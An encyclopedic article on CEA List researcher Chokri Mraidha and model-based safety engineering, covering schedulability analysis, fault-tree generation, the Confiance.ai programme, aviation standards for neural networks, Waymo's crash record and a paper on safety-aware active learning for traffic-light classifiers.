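# Chokri Mraidha and model-based safety engineering for AI systems

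## Mraidha's career, his part in AI safety workshops, and the ideas he starts from

Chokri Mraidha is a computer scientist at CEA List, a French public research institute near Paris. For most of his career he has studied how to design the software inside machines such as cars, where a late answer can do as much harm as a wrong one. Since about 2021 he has also studied how engineers should handle learned components in these machines, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Both subjects involve certification, in which an authority or an independent assessor examines documented evidence and formally finds that a system meets a safety standard. Engineers developed their certification methods for software made of written rules, and much of what Mraidha has co-written since 2021 bears on how far those methods still work for learned components.

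### Career

His employer, the CEA (the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission), has about 16,000 staff, and its work ranges from defence and nuclear energy to industrial technology and basic science. List, its institute for information and communication technology, has more than 400 industrial partners, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *Laboratoire d'intégration de systèmes et de technologies (LIST)*. Mraidha works there in the Embedded and Autonomous Systems Design Laboratory (LSEA). In a job advertisement, *Research Engineer in Model-Based Safety Engineering for Autonomous Systems H/F* (2023), the CEA describes the laboratory's speciality as the model-based design of safety-critical systems, which are systems whose failure can injure or kill people. Model-based design means describing a system formally so that tools can analyse it before anyone builds it. The CEA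 adds that the laboratory has begun early-stage research on systems that adapt themselves and act with some autonomy.

Mraidha's own publications have moved the same way. His entry in dblp, the standard bibliography of computer science, lists 64 items from 2003 to 2025, nearly all conference and workshop papers. The early ones concern real-time software, which has to respond within fixed time limits, and ways of describing it in diagrams precise enough for a computer to execute. More than a third of the 64 date from 2010 to 2014, when he and his colleagues worked mostly on timing: which processor in a car should run which function, in what order, and whether every function will then meet its deadline. "Safety-critical" first appears in a title in 2011, in a paper on duplicating automotive software so that a spare copy can take over. *Model-Driven Architectural Framework towards Safe and Secure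 Nuclear Power Reactors* (Ouni, Aussagues and colleagues, 2021), which Mraidha co-authored, applied the same style of engineering to the digital systems that measure and control what happens in a reactor.

Machine learning first appears in Mraidha's publications in 2021. Two papers that year, both with Takwa Kochbati as first author, use it to group written requirements and draft design models from them, work in which an engineer can catch the tool's mistakes at a desk. A second line of work began the same year with *Human-in-the-Loop Learning Methods Toward Safe DL-Based Autonomous Systems*, a review of whether people who help train a learned component in a vehicle can remove some of the danger. Mraidha wrote it with Prajit Rajendran, Huáscar Espinoza, and Agnès Delaborde of the LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory. The same four wrote most of his later papers on what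 a model learns from. Guillaume Ollier and Fabio Arnez led the papers on finding hazards and on managing risk while a system runs.

His position in author lists has also changed. He was first author of five of the 64 items, the last of them in 2014, and of none of the papers on learned components, where his name is usually at or near the end. In computing, that position often goes to a supervisor. He was the CEA supervisor of Rania Mzid's doctoral thesis, *Rétro-ingénierie des plateformes pour le déploiement des applications temps réel* (2014), according to its jury page. The thesis was defended jointly at Sfax in Tunisia and Brest in Brittany. He and Mzid published six papers together between 2012 and 2019. One of them, *DPMP* (Mzid, Mraidha and colleagues), lists his affiliation in 2013 as List's Laboratory of model driven engineering for embedded systems, so he worked in a modelling group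 years before the word "autonomous" appeared in his address. The recent papers are group work, and their arguments are the group's rather than his alone.

### What certification asks for

Before anyone writes code for a car's brake controller, which turns pressure on the pedal into pressure at the wheels, safety engineers carry out a hazard analysis. This is a systematic search for situations in which the system could cause harm. The engineers then rate each hazard by severity and exposure. Severity is how bad the consequences would be, and exposure is the likelihood of the failure or of the situation in which it does damage. Losing the brakes at motorway speed rates high on both, because it can kill several people and drivers brake on every journey. A brake light that flickers on start-up in a garage rates low on severity, however often it happens.

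IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, turns such judgements into a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliable a safety function must be. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 allows on average fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Each further grade is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows fewer than one in 100 million hours. (Carmakers follow a related standard, ISO 26262, which has its own grades from A to D and also takes into account whether the driver could still avoid the accident.)

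Suppose the analysts settle on SIL 3 for the brake controller, which means fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. A test driver cannot show that by driving. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that λ is below one in 10 million, a tester needs about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 3,000 years in one car. A large fleet takes less time, but the count starts again after any significant software change. Software also fails because somebody made a mistake in it, not because it wears out as a valve does, so IEC 61508 sets no failure rate for code. Instead, it prescribes methods of specifying, writing and checking code for each SIL.

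So most of the evidence that an assessor reads is about how people built the system, and the links between its documents matter as much as the documents. One requirement for the brake controller might be that it commands full pressure within 50 milliseconds of an emergency press on the pedal. To meet this requirement, the design includes a task that runs every 10 milliseconds and that no less urgent task may delay. A function in the code carries out that task, and tests exercise the function at different speeds and with one pedal sensor unplugged. Engineers record these links, and the assessor can follow them in both directions. Tracing them from requirement to test reveals any requirement that nobody implemented, and tracing them back reveals any code that no requirement calls for, which is also alarming in a braking system.

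Engineers often gather this material into an assurance case, a reasoned, auditable argument that evidence about a system's context, design and implementation supports a high-level claim, usually about safety. This definition comes from *Dynamic Assurance Cases for Autonomous Adaptive Systems*, a CEA advertisement for a PhD position that listed Mraidha as the contact.

If the car brakes by itself when a neural network detects a pedestrian in a camera image, the requirement to detect pedestrians in time to stop is easy to write. But the next step is missing, because nobody wrote down what a pedestrian looks like. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that a training program adjusted using example images, and no engineer can point to the weights that implement "a person in a dark coat, half hidden by a van". Testing is also harder. With a written rule, a tester can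 read the code, see where its behaviour changes, and test both sides of that point. With the network, 10,000 correct answers help the tester estimate how often it will be right on similar images, but they don't show which kinds of image it will get wrong.

### The SafeAI and AISafety workshops

Researchers who work on this difficulty have met since 2019 at SafeAI, an annual workshop at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and at its sister workshop AISafety, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The organisers of the 2022 edition of AISafety wrote in their call for papers, EasyChair's *AISafety 2022*, that the technical foundations and assumptions of traditional safety engineering "are inadequate" for systems in which AI algorithms, especially machine learning, act on the physical world with increasing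 autonomy.

They gave no argument for this and did not list the assumptions. The broken chain from requirement to code is one obvious candidate, and the thesis offer supplies another. Engineers traditionally complete an assurance case before a system goes into use, so the case depends on predictions of how the system will behave and what it will encounter. The CEA reports the argument that this cannot work for systems that keep learning and adapting in operation, and proposes safety reasoning that engineers keep revising with data from the running system. That objection covers fewer systems than the sentence in the call. If the manufacturer freezes the network before sale, its weights do not change after assessment, and only the predictions about its surroundings can go out of date. The broken chain affects both frozen and adapting networks. CEA-List takes a position close to the workshop's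 on its website, which says that AI "simply cannot provide the necessary assurances" on matters such as robustness and safety, and counts this among the main obstacles to its use in industry.

The organisers seem to have still seen some use in what they called "inadequate", because the same call invites papers on safety standards and certification, continuous verification, and experience from cars, health care and critical infrastructure. It also invites papers on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, on keeping advanced systems open to correction and interruption, and on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Few meetings cover all these subjects. A year earlier, CPS-VO's *SafeAI 2021* had set out the organisers' aims for SafeAI, which were to treat safety as a design principle rather than an option, and to connect short-term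 with long-term problems and industry with universities.

The organisers were a similar mixture. Six people helped to organise SafeAI in 2021, 2022 and 2023 and AISafety in 2022 and 2024, among them John McDermid of the University of York, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a panel at the Washington workshop on artificial general intelligence and alignment, with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two others, and another on Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI for industry. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2021), in the opening slides of *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, told participants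 that with so many perspectives in the room it was probably possible to criticise any paper harshly, and asked them to be constructive. Each presenter of a full paper had ten minutes, after which a discussant reviewed the session's papers critically in front of everyone.

Mraidha took part as a reviewer and as an author. He sat on the programme committees of SafeAI 2021, SafeAI 2023 and AISafety 2024, which read the submissions and decided which to accept. Each committee had more than forty members, from universities and from firms such as NVIDIA, Renault and BMW. The SafeAI 2023 committee accepted 17 of 48 submissions as full papers and another 11 as posters. The 2024 workshop, in Jeju, South Korea, accepted 8 of 11 submissions, as Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*. At least two committee members read each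 paper, and they knew who had written it.

Mraidha co-wrote *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Safe Exploration through Anomaly Prediction and Intervention* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022), a SafeAI 2022 paper on human help for driving systems that learn by trial and error. He also co-wrote a paper at AISafety 2022 on choosing training examples with safety in mind, and one at AISafety 2023 on errors that a model makes with confidence.

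Mraidha did not help organise any of the five editions that the six ran, but at least one colleague from CEA List did each time. Espinoza was at CEA List when he helped to run SafeAI 2021. By 2022 he had moved to ECSEL, the European Union's partnership with the electronics industry, and Gabriel Pedroza of CEA List had joined the organisers (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). Pedroza stayed on as an organiser for the later editions. By 2024 he had left for the engineering software firm ANSYS, and the organiser from CEA List was Fabio Arnez, one of Mraidha's co-authors. Mraidha himself was a regular reviewer and contributor.

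### European projects

TAILOR, one of five European "networks of excellence" to which CEA List belongs, part-funded two of Mraidha's papers on learned components. CEA List's *A European strategy* (2025) gives TAILOR's subject as trustworthy AI. The European Union uses such networks to connect laboratories that already work on a topic, so we can infer little about the direction of the two papers from TAILOR's funding, except that they fitted a very broad theme.

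MedSecurance and INSAFEDARE had narrower aims, and both brought him into medical work. MedSecurance, which its members presented at a medical informatics conference in 2023, concerned "security-for-safety" assurance for internet-connected medical devices. If an intruder can change the dose an insulin pump delivers, the security flaw endangers the patient, so a safety argument that ignores intruders is incomplete. In the thesis offer, the CEA also asked for safety assurance that takes account of security.

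INSAFEDARE, presented at the same conference series a year later, sought ways to assess and assure data sets so that regulators can rely on them in their decisions. These included synthetic data, which a program generates to stand in for real records. Synthetic data are attractive in medicine because hospitals cannot freely share patients' files, but the generated records may lack the rare case that matters most. Regulators who have to judge a learned component have a particular interest in assessing data, because the training data define much of what the component should do, as written requirements do for a brake controller. Mraidha is fifth of 28 authors on the paper that introduced MedSecurance and nineteenth of 25 on the one for INSAFEDARE. The author lists show that he and Nikolaos Matragkas, a colleague from CEA List, took part in both projects, but not which of the ideas were Mraidha's.

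## Analysing a system from its model before it is built

Before he turned to learned components, Mraidha worked on another source of safety evidence, the analysis of a system's model before the system is built. For example, an engineer who describes a brake controller precisely enough can calculate whether it will respond in time, or which broken part would disable it, and can correct any problems by editing the diagram before cars are on the road.

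### Models and Papyrus

The description is usually a model in UML (Unified Modelling Language), a standard set of diagrams for software, or in SysML (Systems Modelling Language), which builds on UML to cover whole systems, including hardware. A SysML model of the brake controller appears on screen as boxes for the pedal sensor, computer and hydraulic valve, joined by lines. The modelling tool stores each box as a record with defined inputs and outputs, so another program can trace a signal from the pedal to the valve. Engineers then attach data to the boxes. For a timing analysis, they enter how long and how often each function runs, and for a safety analysis, how each part can fail.

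UML allows such additions through profiles, which are extensions for a particular field. The profile for timing is MARTE (Modeling and Analysis of Real-Time and Embedded systems). Gérard and Selic explain that it replaced an older profile that depended on the first version of UML. In the *Reference MARTE Tutorial* (2007) by Thales, CEA and INRIA, a converter translates the annotated model into the input of a specialised analysis tool, and another brings the results back into the model, where the designer can see them. Different tools can analyse the same kind of model. Mraidha co-wrote *Using MDE and Priority Time Petri Nets for the schedulability analysis* (2012) with Hadj Kacem, Mahfoudhi and colleagues. It translates UML activity diagrams with MARTE annotations into Petri nets, a mathematical notation for processes that run side by side, and uses these to check deadlines.

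CEA List's own tool for making such models is the open-source Papyrus. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Papyrus*, it supports UML, SysML and MARTE, and its developers have built it on the Eclipse software platform since 2008. A version that runs in a web browser followed in April 2026. Extensions can simulate a model, analyse its safety or generate program code from it. CEA-List's *Papyrus, open-source model-based system engineering platform* gives examples from industry. For SNCF Réseau, which runs France's railway infrastructure, CEA List and the firm Systerel developed a version that produces the model of a signal box from general signalling rules and the details of one location. Another version, developed with the Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi alliance, automatically checks a car's software configuration after engineers add a function.

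### Checking deadlines with Optimum

The programs in a car consist of tasks that share processors. Schedulability analysis checks whether every task can finish before its deadline. *Optimum* (Mraidha, Tucci-Piergiovanni and Gérard, 2011) describes this check as usually coming late. A designer used experience to divide the software into tasks, then looked for a mathematical test that suited the result. There might be no suitable test, and a design that could never meet its deadlines might go unnoticed until this late stage.

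Optimum, their alternative, does the check earlier. It starts from a functional model, which sets out what the software must do but not which task will do it. The engineers first describe the workload by listing each critical scenario, such as an emergency press on the brake pedal, with the functions it triggers and the deadline for the whole chain. They then propose a threading strategy, which divides the functions into tasks and gives each task the properties the scheduler needs, such as a priority. They can test several strategies and choose the best before anyone writes code. In a later book chapter, *Schedulability Analysis at Early Design Stages with MARTE*, Mraidha, Tucci-Piergiovanni and Gerard (2014) call this the first method of its kind based on UML and MARTE.

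A standard test for tasks on one processor, where an urgent task can interrupt a less urgent one, calculates each task's worst-case response time:

R_i = C_i + Σ ⌈R_i / T_j⌉ · C_j

Here R_i is the longest time that task *i* can take from becoming ready to finishing, and C_i is the processor time it needs if nothing interrupts it. The sum covers every task *j* with a higher priority, and T_j is that task's period, the interval between its starts. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number, so ⌈R_i / T_j⌉ is the number of times task *j* can run before task *i* finishes. R_i appears on both sides because a task that takes longer is also interrupted more often. To solve the equation, one starts with a guess for R_i, calculates the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess until the value stops changing.

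Suppose three tasks run for 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds, with periods of 4, 6 and 12 milliseconds. Each must finish before its next start, and the more often a task runs, the higher its priority. For the 3 ms task, which has the lowest priority, the calculation goes like this:

| Guess (ms) | Runs of the 1 ms task | Runs of the 2 ms task | New total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
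| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |

So the task finishes within 10 ms, even if all three tasks become ready at the same moment, and meets its 12 ms deadline. A cruder test, published by Liu and Layland in 1973, could not have confirmed this. It guarantees that three such tasks will meet their deadlines only if they keep the processor busy for no more than about 78 per cent of the time, and these three keep it busy for 83 per cent.

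Suppose the designer now gives the 3 ms task the highest priority, perhaps because its function seems the most important, and leaves the other two in the same order. The 2 ms task may then need 7 ms to finish, missing its 6 ms deadline. Only the threading strategy has changed, while the functions and the processor are the same. Optimum should catch this kind of mistake while it is still easy to correct.

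The result is only as accurate as the run times used, and engineers use Optimum before there is finished code to measure. They therefore rely on estimates, or on time budgets that programmers must later meet. Mraidha and Ernest Wozniak later wrote two papers about such budgets for car software, in 2012 and 2014, according to dblp. Timing analysis also works fairly well for learned components. Many neural networks do the same number of calculations for every image, whatever it shows, so engineers can often bound a network's run time even when they can't predict its output.

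### Spare copies and whole-car architectures

A system that meets all its deadlines can still fail if its processor fails. One remedy is replication, or running a spare copy of the software elsewhere. AUTOSAR is the car industry's common standard for software architecture, and its meta-model defines what a description of car software can contain. *A UML Model-Based Approach for Replication Assessment of AUTOSAR Safety-Critical Applications* (Tucci-Piergiovanni, Mraidha and colleagues, 2011) extends this meta-model so that engineers can compare replication strategies in the model and predict whether a given one is feasible.

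Spare copies take up processor time, so a design that includes them may not be feasible. If a second processor already runs the three tasks from the example above, adding a copy of another 2 ms task that runs every 6 ms would bring its total load to 117 per cent. A copy that stays idle until the original fails would need less time in normal operation, but it would take over more slowly. Because adding copies for safety can make deadlines harder to meet, it makes sense to analyse safety and timing from one model. This paper is among the closest to safety analysis proper in Mraidha's work before 2021.

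Checking arrangements one at a time quickly becomes impractical. Ten functions on four processors allow more than a million placements, even before anyone sets priorities or adds spare components. *Automatic optimisation of system architectures using EAST-ADL*, a 2013 journal article that Mraidha wrote with eight others, is about using software to search for good arrangements. EAST-ADL is a language for describing a car's electronics, from the features a driver notices down to the hardware. There is rarely a single best design. A second pedal sensor, for example, makes a total loss of braking less likely, but it costs money and adds work for the processor. Optimisers of this kind therefore usually return a set of designs for people to choose from, none of which can improve on one measure without getting worse on another.

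A 2015 article with twelve authors, *Model-Based Analysis and Engineering of Automotive Architectures with EAST-ADL: Revisited*, covered the analysis of car architectures more broadly. The same group, apart from one author, had written an earlier text on the subject. In that text, Tucci-Piergiovanni, Chen and colleagues gave affiliations at Volvo, Fiat's research centre, universities and CEA List, so industry was involved in the work. Mraidha's contribution is harder to determine because the 2015 article lists its authors alphabetically after the first two.

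### Sophia and fault trees

Two of those twelve authors, Nataliya Yakymets and Agnès Lanusse of CEA List, also developed Sophia, which connects system models to safety analysis. Sophia began in 2009 as a modelling language designed by Cancila, Terrier and colleagues at the CEA and the train maker Alstom (*SOPHIA*). In 2014, Yakymets, Julho and Lanusse presented it as a framework for safety analysis. *Model-driven multi-level safety analysis of critical systems* (Yakymets, Perin and Lanusse, 2015) explains that Sophia runs safety analyses automatically, connects the model to formal analysis tools and displays the results in the model. Mraidha's publication list contains no paper on Sophia, which is the work of his colleagues, several of whom have written other papers with him.

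Yakymets, Jaber and Lanusse (2012) were motivated by a practical problem. In their slides for a 2012 workshop, *Model-based system engineering for safety analysis of complex systems*, they complained that engineers did most safety analysis by hand, slowly and with many errors, and without strong links to the people designing the system. If the design changes and the safety team keeps working from an old version, its analysis no longer matches the system.

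A fault tree, one of the standard analyses, starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works down to the failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins failures that are each enough to cause the event, and an AND gate joins failures that must happen together. In *Model-based System Engineering for Fault Tree Generation and Analysis*, Yakymets, Jaber and Lanusse generated a fault tree from a SysML model made in Papyrus. Their example is a system that detects trains on a section of track. When the section is empty, a generator sends current to a relay, which closes a set of contacts and switches on a green light. When a train arrives, its axle short-circuits the track, the relay releases the contacts, and the light turns red. Their top event was the green light being off when there is no train.

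For each block in the model, the engineer writes down what could make its output wrong. For the relay, this might be "the relay has failed, or no current is reaching it". A converter turns the model into AltaRica, a formal language in which every part starts out working and can move into a failed state. A checking tool then searches for every minimal cut set, a combination of failures that causes the top event but would not if any one of them were removed. The software completes the tree by joining the failures in each set with an AND gate and all the sets with a single OR gate.

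The tool found five minimal cut sets, each a single failure that is enough to put the light out: the generator, the relay, the contacts, the green light, and the block for the train's axle (presumably a short circuit with no train there). Another tool used the parts' failure rates to calculate a probability of 2.63 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 380, for the top event.

Designers can use such a tree to estimate how a change would affect the probability of the top event. Suppose each of the five parts fails with a probability of 0.0005, so that the top event has a probability of about 0.0025. The designers then add a second generator that can power the relay alone. When they update the model and rerun the tools, the pair "generator 1 and generator 2" replaces the single failure "generator". If the two generators fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.00000025. But the probability of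 the top event only falls to about 0.002, because each of the other four parts can still cause it alone. If both generators draw on the same fuel tank, their failures are not independent, and the model has to include the tank.

Automation removes much of the copying and keeps the fault tree consistent with the design, but people still choose the top event and describe the failures. A green light that fails to come on only delays trains, but a green light when a train is on the track is dangerous and needs its own tree. A failure that nobody entered in the model can't appear in any tree, which is a serious gap for a neural network whose failures nobody can list in advance. The train example has only a few parts, so it shows that the chain of tools works, but not how much time the tools save or how many mistakes they prevent on a large system. The 2015 paper on Sophia addresses large systems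 and illustrates its method with a transport example.

### Confiance.ai

France tried to extend this kind of engineering to AI in Confiance.ai, a research programme that began in 2021. The state funded it through its France 2030 investment plan. The programme had thirteen founding members, including Airbus, Renault, Thales and the CEA, and about fifty partners in all, according to CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024). The announcement does not mention Mraidha.

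The programme's main product was an "end-to-end" method for building critical systems that contain machine learning, from the first specification to operation. Awadid, Robert and Langlois explain in *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems* that it seemed necessary because no detailed step-by-step guide to developing such systems existed. They modelled the engineering work itself as a system, with diagrams showing each activity, who performs it and what it passes on to the next. They used Capella, a different modelling tool from Papyrus, and the programme had to commission an extension because Capella could not represent everything they needed. They took the outline of the method from draft standards and the detail from interviews with the programme's researchers and from the researchers' documents.

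An engineer who has just trained a network can open the evaluation step, select robustness, and find the tasks and the tools for them. Confiance.ai offered two ways to evaluate robustness. The engineer can disturb the test data and measure how much the network's outputs change, or use formal verification, which examines the network's internal structure to prove mathematically that it has a required property. Formal verification takes a lot of resources, so the programme recommended it only for networks that have already done well in the tests.

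The fault tree that Sophia generates from a SysML model makes a prediction about the train detector. A model of the engineering process shows which checks the team should perform and which they skipped, but it predicts nothing about the neural network. Assessors can use this information, as they do with ordinary software. However, they also need reason to believe that the checks find the dangerous errors, which a diagram of the process cannot provide.

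Awadid and colleagues acknowledged that the method did not yet cover every engineering step, and that the programme had tested its parts separately, each on its own case, rather than in sequence. CEA-List describes a trial at Renault, on a system that inspects welds on vehicle frames, as the first end-to-end evaluation. Quality managers had hesitated to use the system even though it had proved feasible. Another trial involved a system at the gas company Air Liquide that counted bottles badly at night and in rain or snow. The company's engineers cleaned up the images and converted night scenes to day, and reached a precision above 98 per cent without retraining the network. These results are useful, but bottle counting is not safety-critical, and a braking system would need a far lower failure rate.

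By the time the programme ended in September 2024, its members had put the method and more than sixty software components online. They decided to set up a successor, open to the rest of Europe, to maintain and spread them. ActuIA, a French news site, calls this successor the European Trustworthy AI Foundation. It is also meant to help create a European scheme for evaluating and labelling AI systems.

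### Standards for learned components in 2026

The draft standards that Confiance.ai followed came partly from aviation, where people have worked on certifying machine learning for years. Engineers traditionally picture development as a V, specifying the system in growing detail down the left side and verifying it piece by piece up the right. In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, adapted this to machine learning by turning the V into a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The team derives the data requirements from the system requirements, collects and labels the data, trains the network, and evaluates it on examples kept out of training. It then transfers the network to the aircraft's hardware and checks that its performance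 is preserved. Finally, it independently verifies that it used the right data throughout.

The W partly restores the broken link between requirement and code by tracing it through the data. If the system must detect aircraft at dusk, an assessor can ask for the dusk images. This requires a description of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* warns that the reliability of the result depends directly on how correct and complete that description is.

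Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International (G-34) and EUROCAE (WG-114), two bodies that write aviation standards, has been turning such ideas into a common document. The document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, went out for public comment in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By late October 2026 it was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* listed a new target date of 31 December. Supporting material, including an analysis of what the document lacks for systems that learn by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

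In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the regulations for particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also consulted until 12 August on a new edition of its technical guidance. Earlier editions covered AI that assists people or works alongside them. The new one also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and AI that learns by trial and error.

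The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has got further with publication. ISO/IEC 5338, which Confiance.ai used while it was still a draft, appeared in 2023 and describes the life cycle of AI systems in general terms, for any industry. At the end of 2024, ISO issued ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in cars. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard and with less agreement among its members.

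## Using safety analysis to decide what a model learns from

The W-shaped process requires a team to collect the right data, but a self-driving project can record far more images than people could label. In *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment*, Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues (2022) proposed using safety analysis to help decide which images people should label. In this AISafety 2022 position paper, they argue for the method without testing it. Mraidha is the last author. Their example is a neural network that classifies traffic lights in camera images as red, orange or green.

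### The argument

An end-to-end self-driving system is trained as a whole to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking. A modular system divides the work among components, such as one that recognises traffic lights and another that plans the route through a junction. The authors hold that engineers cannot feasibly certify end-to-end systems, which usually consist entirely of models that nobody can interpret. They therefore work on one component of a modular system.

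They acknowledge that this component is opaque too. If it mistakes a red light for green, the planner may send the car into crossing traffic. A failure in one component can endanger the whole system unless the rest of the system catches every mistake. The authors conclude that engineers should train the component to be as robust as possible to unfamiliar situations. But labelling is slow and expensive, and the usual methods of choosing images to label favour those the network is uncertain about or those that look unlike its training data. Neither criterion accounts for how much harm a mistake could do, so the authors want the choice to depend on risk as well.

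The case for risk-based training does not depend on the paper's claim about certification, which explains the choice of a modular design. If people can label only some of the images, and some mistakes are worse than others, it makes sense to consider risk when choosing which ones to label. This is just as true of an end-to-end system.

### Can a road record replace certification?

Someone who doubts that claim might suggest judging an opaque system by how it drives, since crashes can be counted equally well for both designs. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, it calculates a reduction of 95 per cent, or about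 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute's figures varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different mileages and may not count the same crashes, but the gap between their San Francisco figures is a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

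These figures are strong evidence that the cars crash less than people do on the city streets where they operate, but they are not enough to confirm a high safety integrity level. At an average of 20 miles an hour, a plausible speed in city traffic, 271 million miles take about 13.6 million hours, less than half the failure-free time needed to confirm SIL 3. Waymo also approves each software release separately, so the miles belong to many versions. American drivers have roughly one death per 80 million miles, so even at the human rate this record would contain only three or four deaths, too few for a precise comparison. Another limit, which analysts have raised, is that the miles come only from urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

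Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas that offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The company said that no collisions or injuries had resulted, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. If so, a crash count would not include these incidents,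 even if the cars came close to hitting workers.

A road record cannot replace certification, because it accumulates only after the cars are allowed on the road and covers only the conditions they have met there. Waymo similarly uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before the cars use it, and treats the crash data as a later check on that process.

The episode casts some doubt on the paper's first premise, though. California had given Waymo a permit, and Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department added the freeway restriction by modifying that permit. A permit is not certification against a safety standard, so the premise may well be true as intended. But regulators evidently have other ways to control cars that depend on machine learning.

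### Four blindspots

The method that the authors want to improve is active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people should label. Engineers start with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. They train the network on the first, use it to pick images from the second, have people label these, and train again. The aim is to spend the labelling budget on the network's blindspots, meaning the kinds of input on which it is likely to fail. Rajendran and colleagues distinguish four:

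- **Model blindspots** are images on which the network is unsure of its own answer. It may give red and green almost equal probability when a light is small and blurred.
- **Data blindspots** are areas that the training set doesn't cover. If every training image shows daylight, a night scene falls into one, and the network's answer deserves little trust even if it is confident.
- **Human-identified blindspots** involve knowledge that a person brings to the image. Suppose one light is for traffic turning left and another for traffic going straight on. If the car is in the rightmost lane, a person knows that only the second light matters.
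- **Safety blindspots** are images that could endanger the whole car if the network got them wrong, such as a red light in front of a pedestrian crossing.

An image can belong to several of these kinds at once. The practical difficulty is giving each kind a number so that software can rank millions of images.

### Measuring uncertainty and diversity

For model blindspots the authors use entropy, a standard measure of how widely a prediction spreads over the possible answers:

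H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the probability that the network gives to class *i*. (The printed formula has an extra p_i in front of the sum, evidently by mistake.) With three classes and logarithms to base 3, entropy runs from 0 for complete confidence to 1 for complete doubt. An image that the network rates as 98 per cent red and 1 per cent each for the other colours has an entropy of about 0.10. One rated as 50 per cent red, 40 per cent green and 10 per cent orange has an entropy of about 0.86, so it goes to a person first. The researchers planned to average over an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task, because a single network's confidence can be unreliable.

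Entropy misses images that the network is confidently wrong about, and diversity is meant to catch some of these. The method records the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of each neuron's output in one of the network's later layers, over all the training images. For a new image with outputs f_i, it calculates a Z-score for each neuron, (f_i − μ_i)/σ_i, which is the number of standard deviations between the output and its mean. The average over the layer's N neurons is the image's diversity score.

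As printed, the paper's formula lets positive and negative deviations cancel out in this average. If one neuron's output is three standard deviations above its mean and another's is three below, the image is clearly unusual, but its average is zero. Anyone who implements the formula literally could therefore miss some of the most unusual images in the pool. Taking absolute values before averaging would fix this, giving 3 in the example.

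### Ambiguity and criticality

The other two blindspots require human judgement. The annotators who label the images rate how ambiguous each one seems to them, from "very low" to "very high". The authors prefer this to discarding ambiguous images, because the training set may lack slightly confusing scenes. At night, for instance, the tail lights of the cars ahead can distract from a red signal. The top rating is a little muddled because it stands for a corner case "with safety implications", which mixes difficulty with danger, even though danger has its own score.

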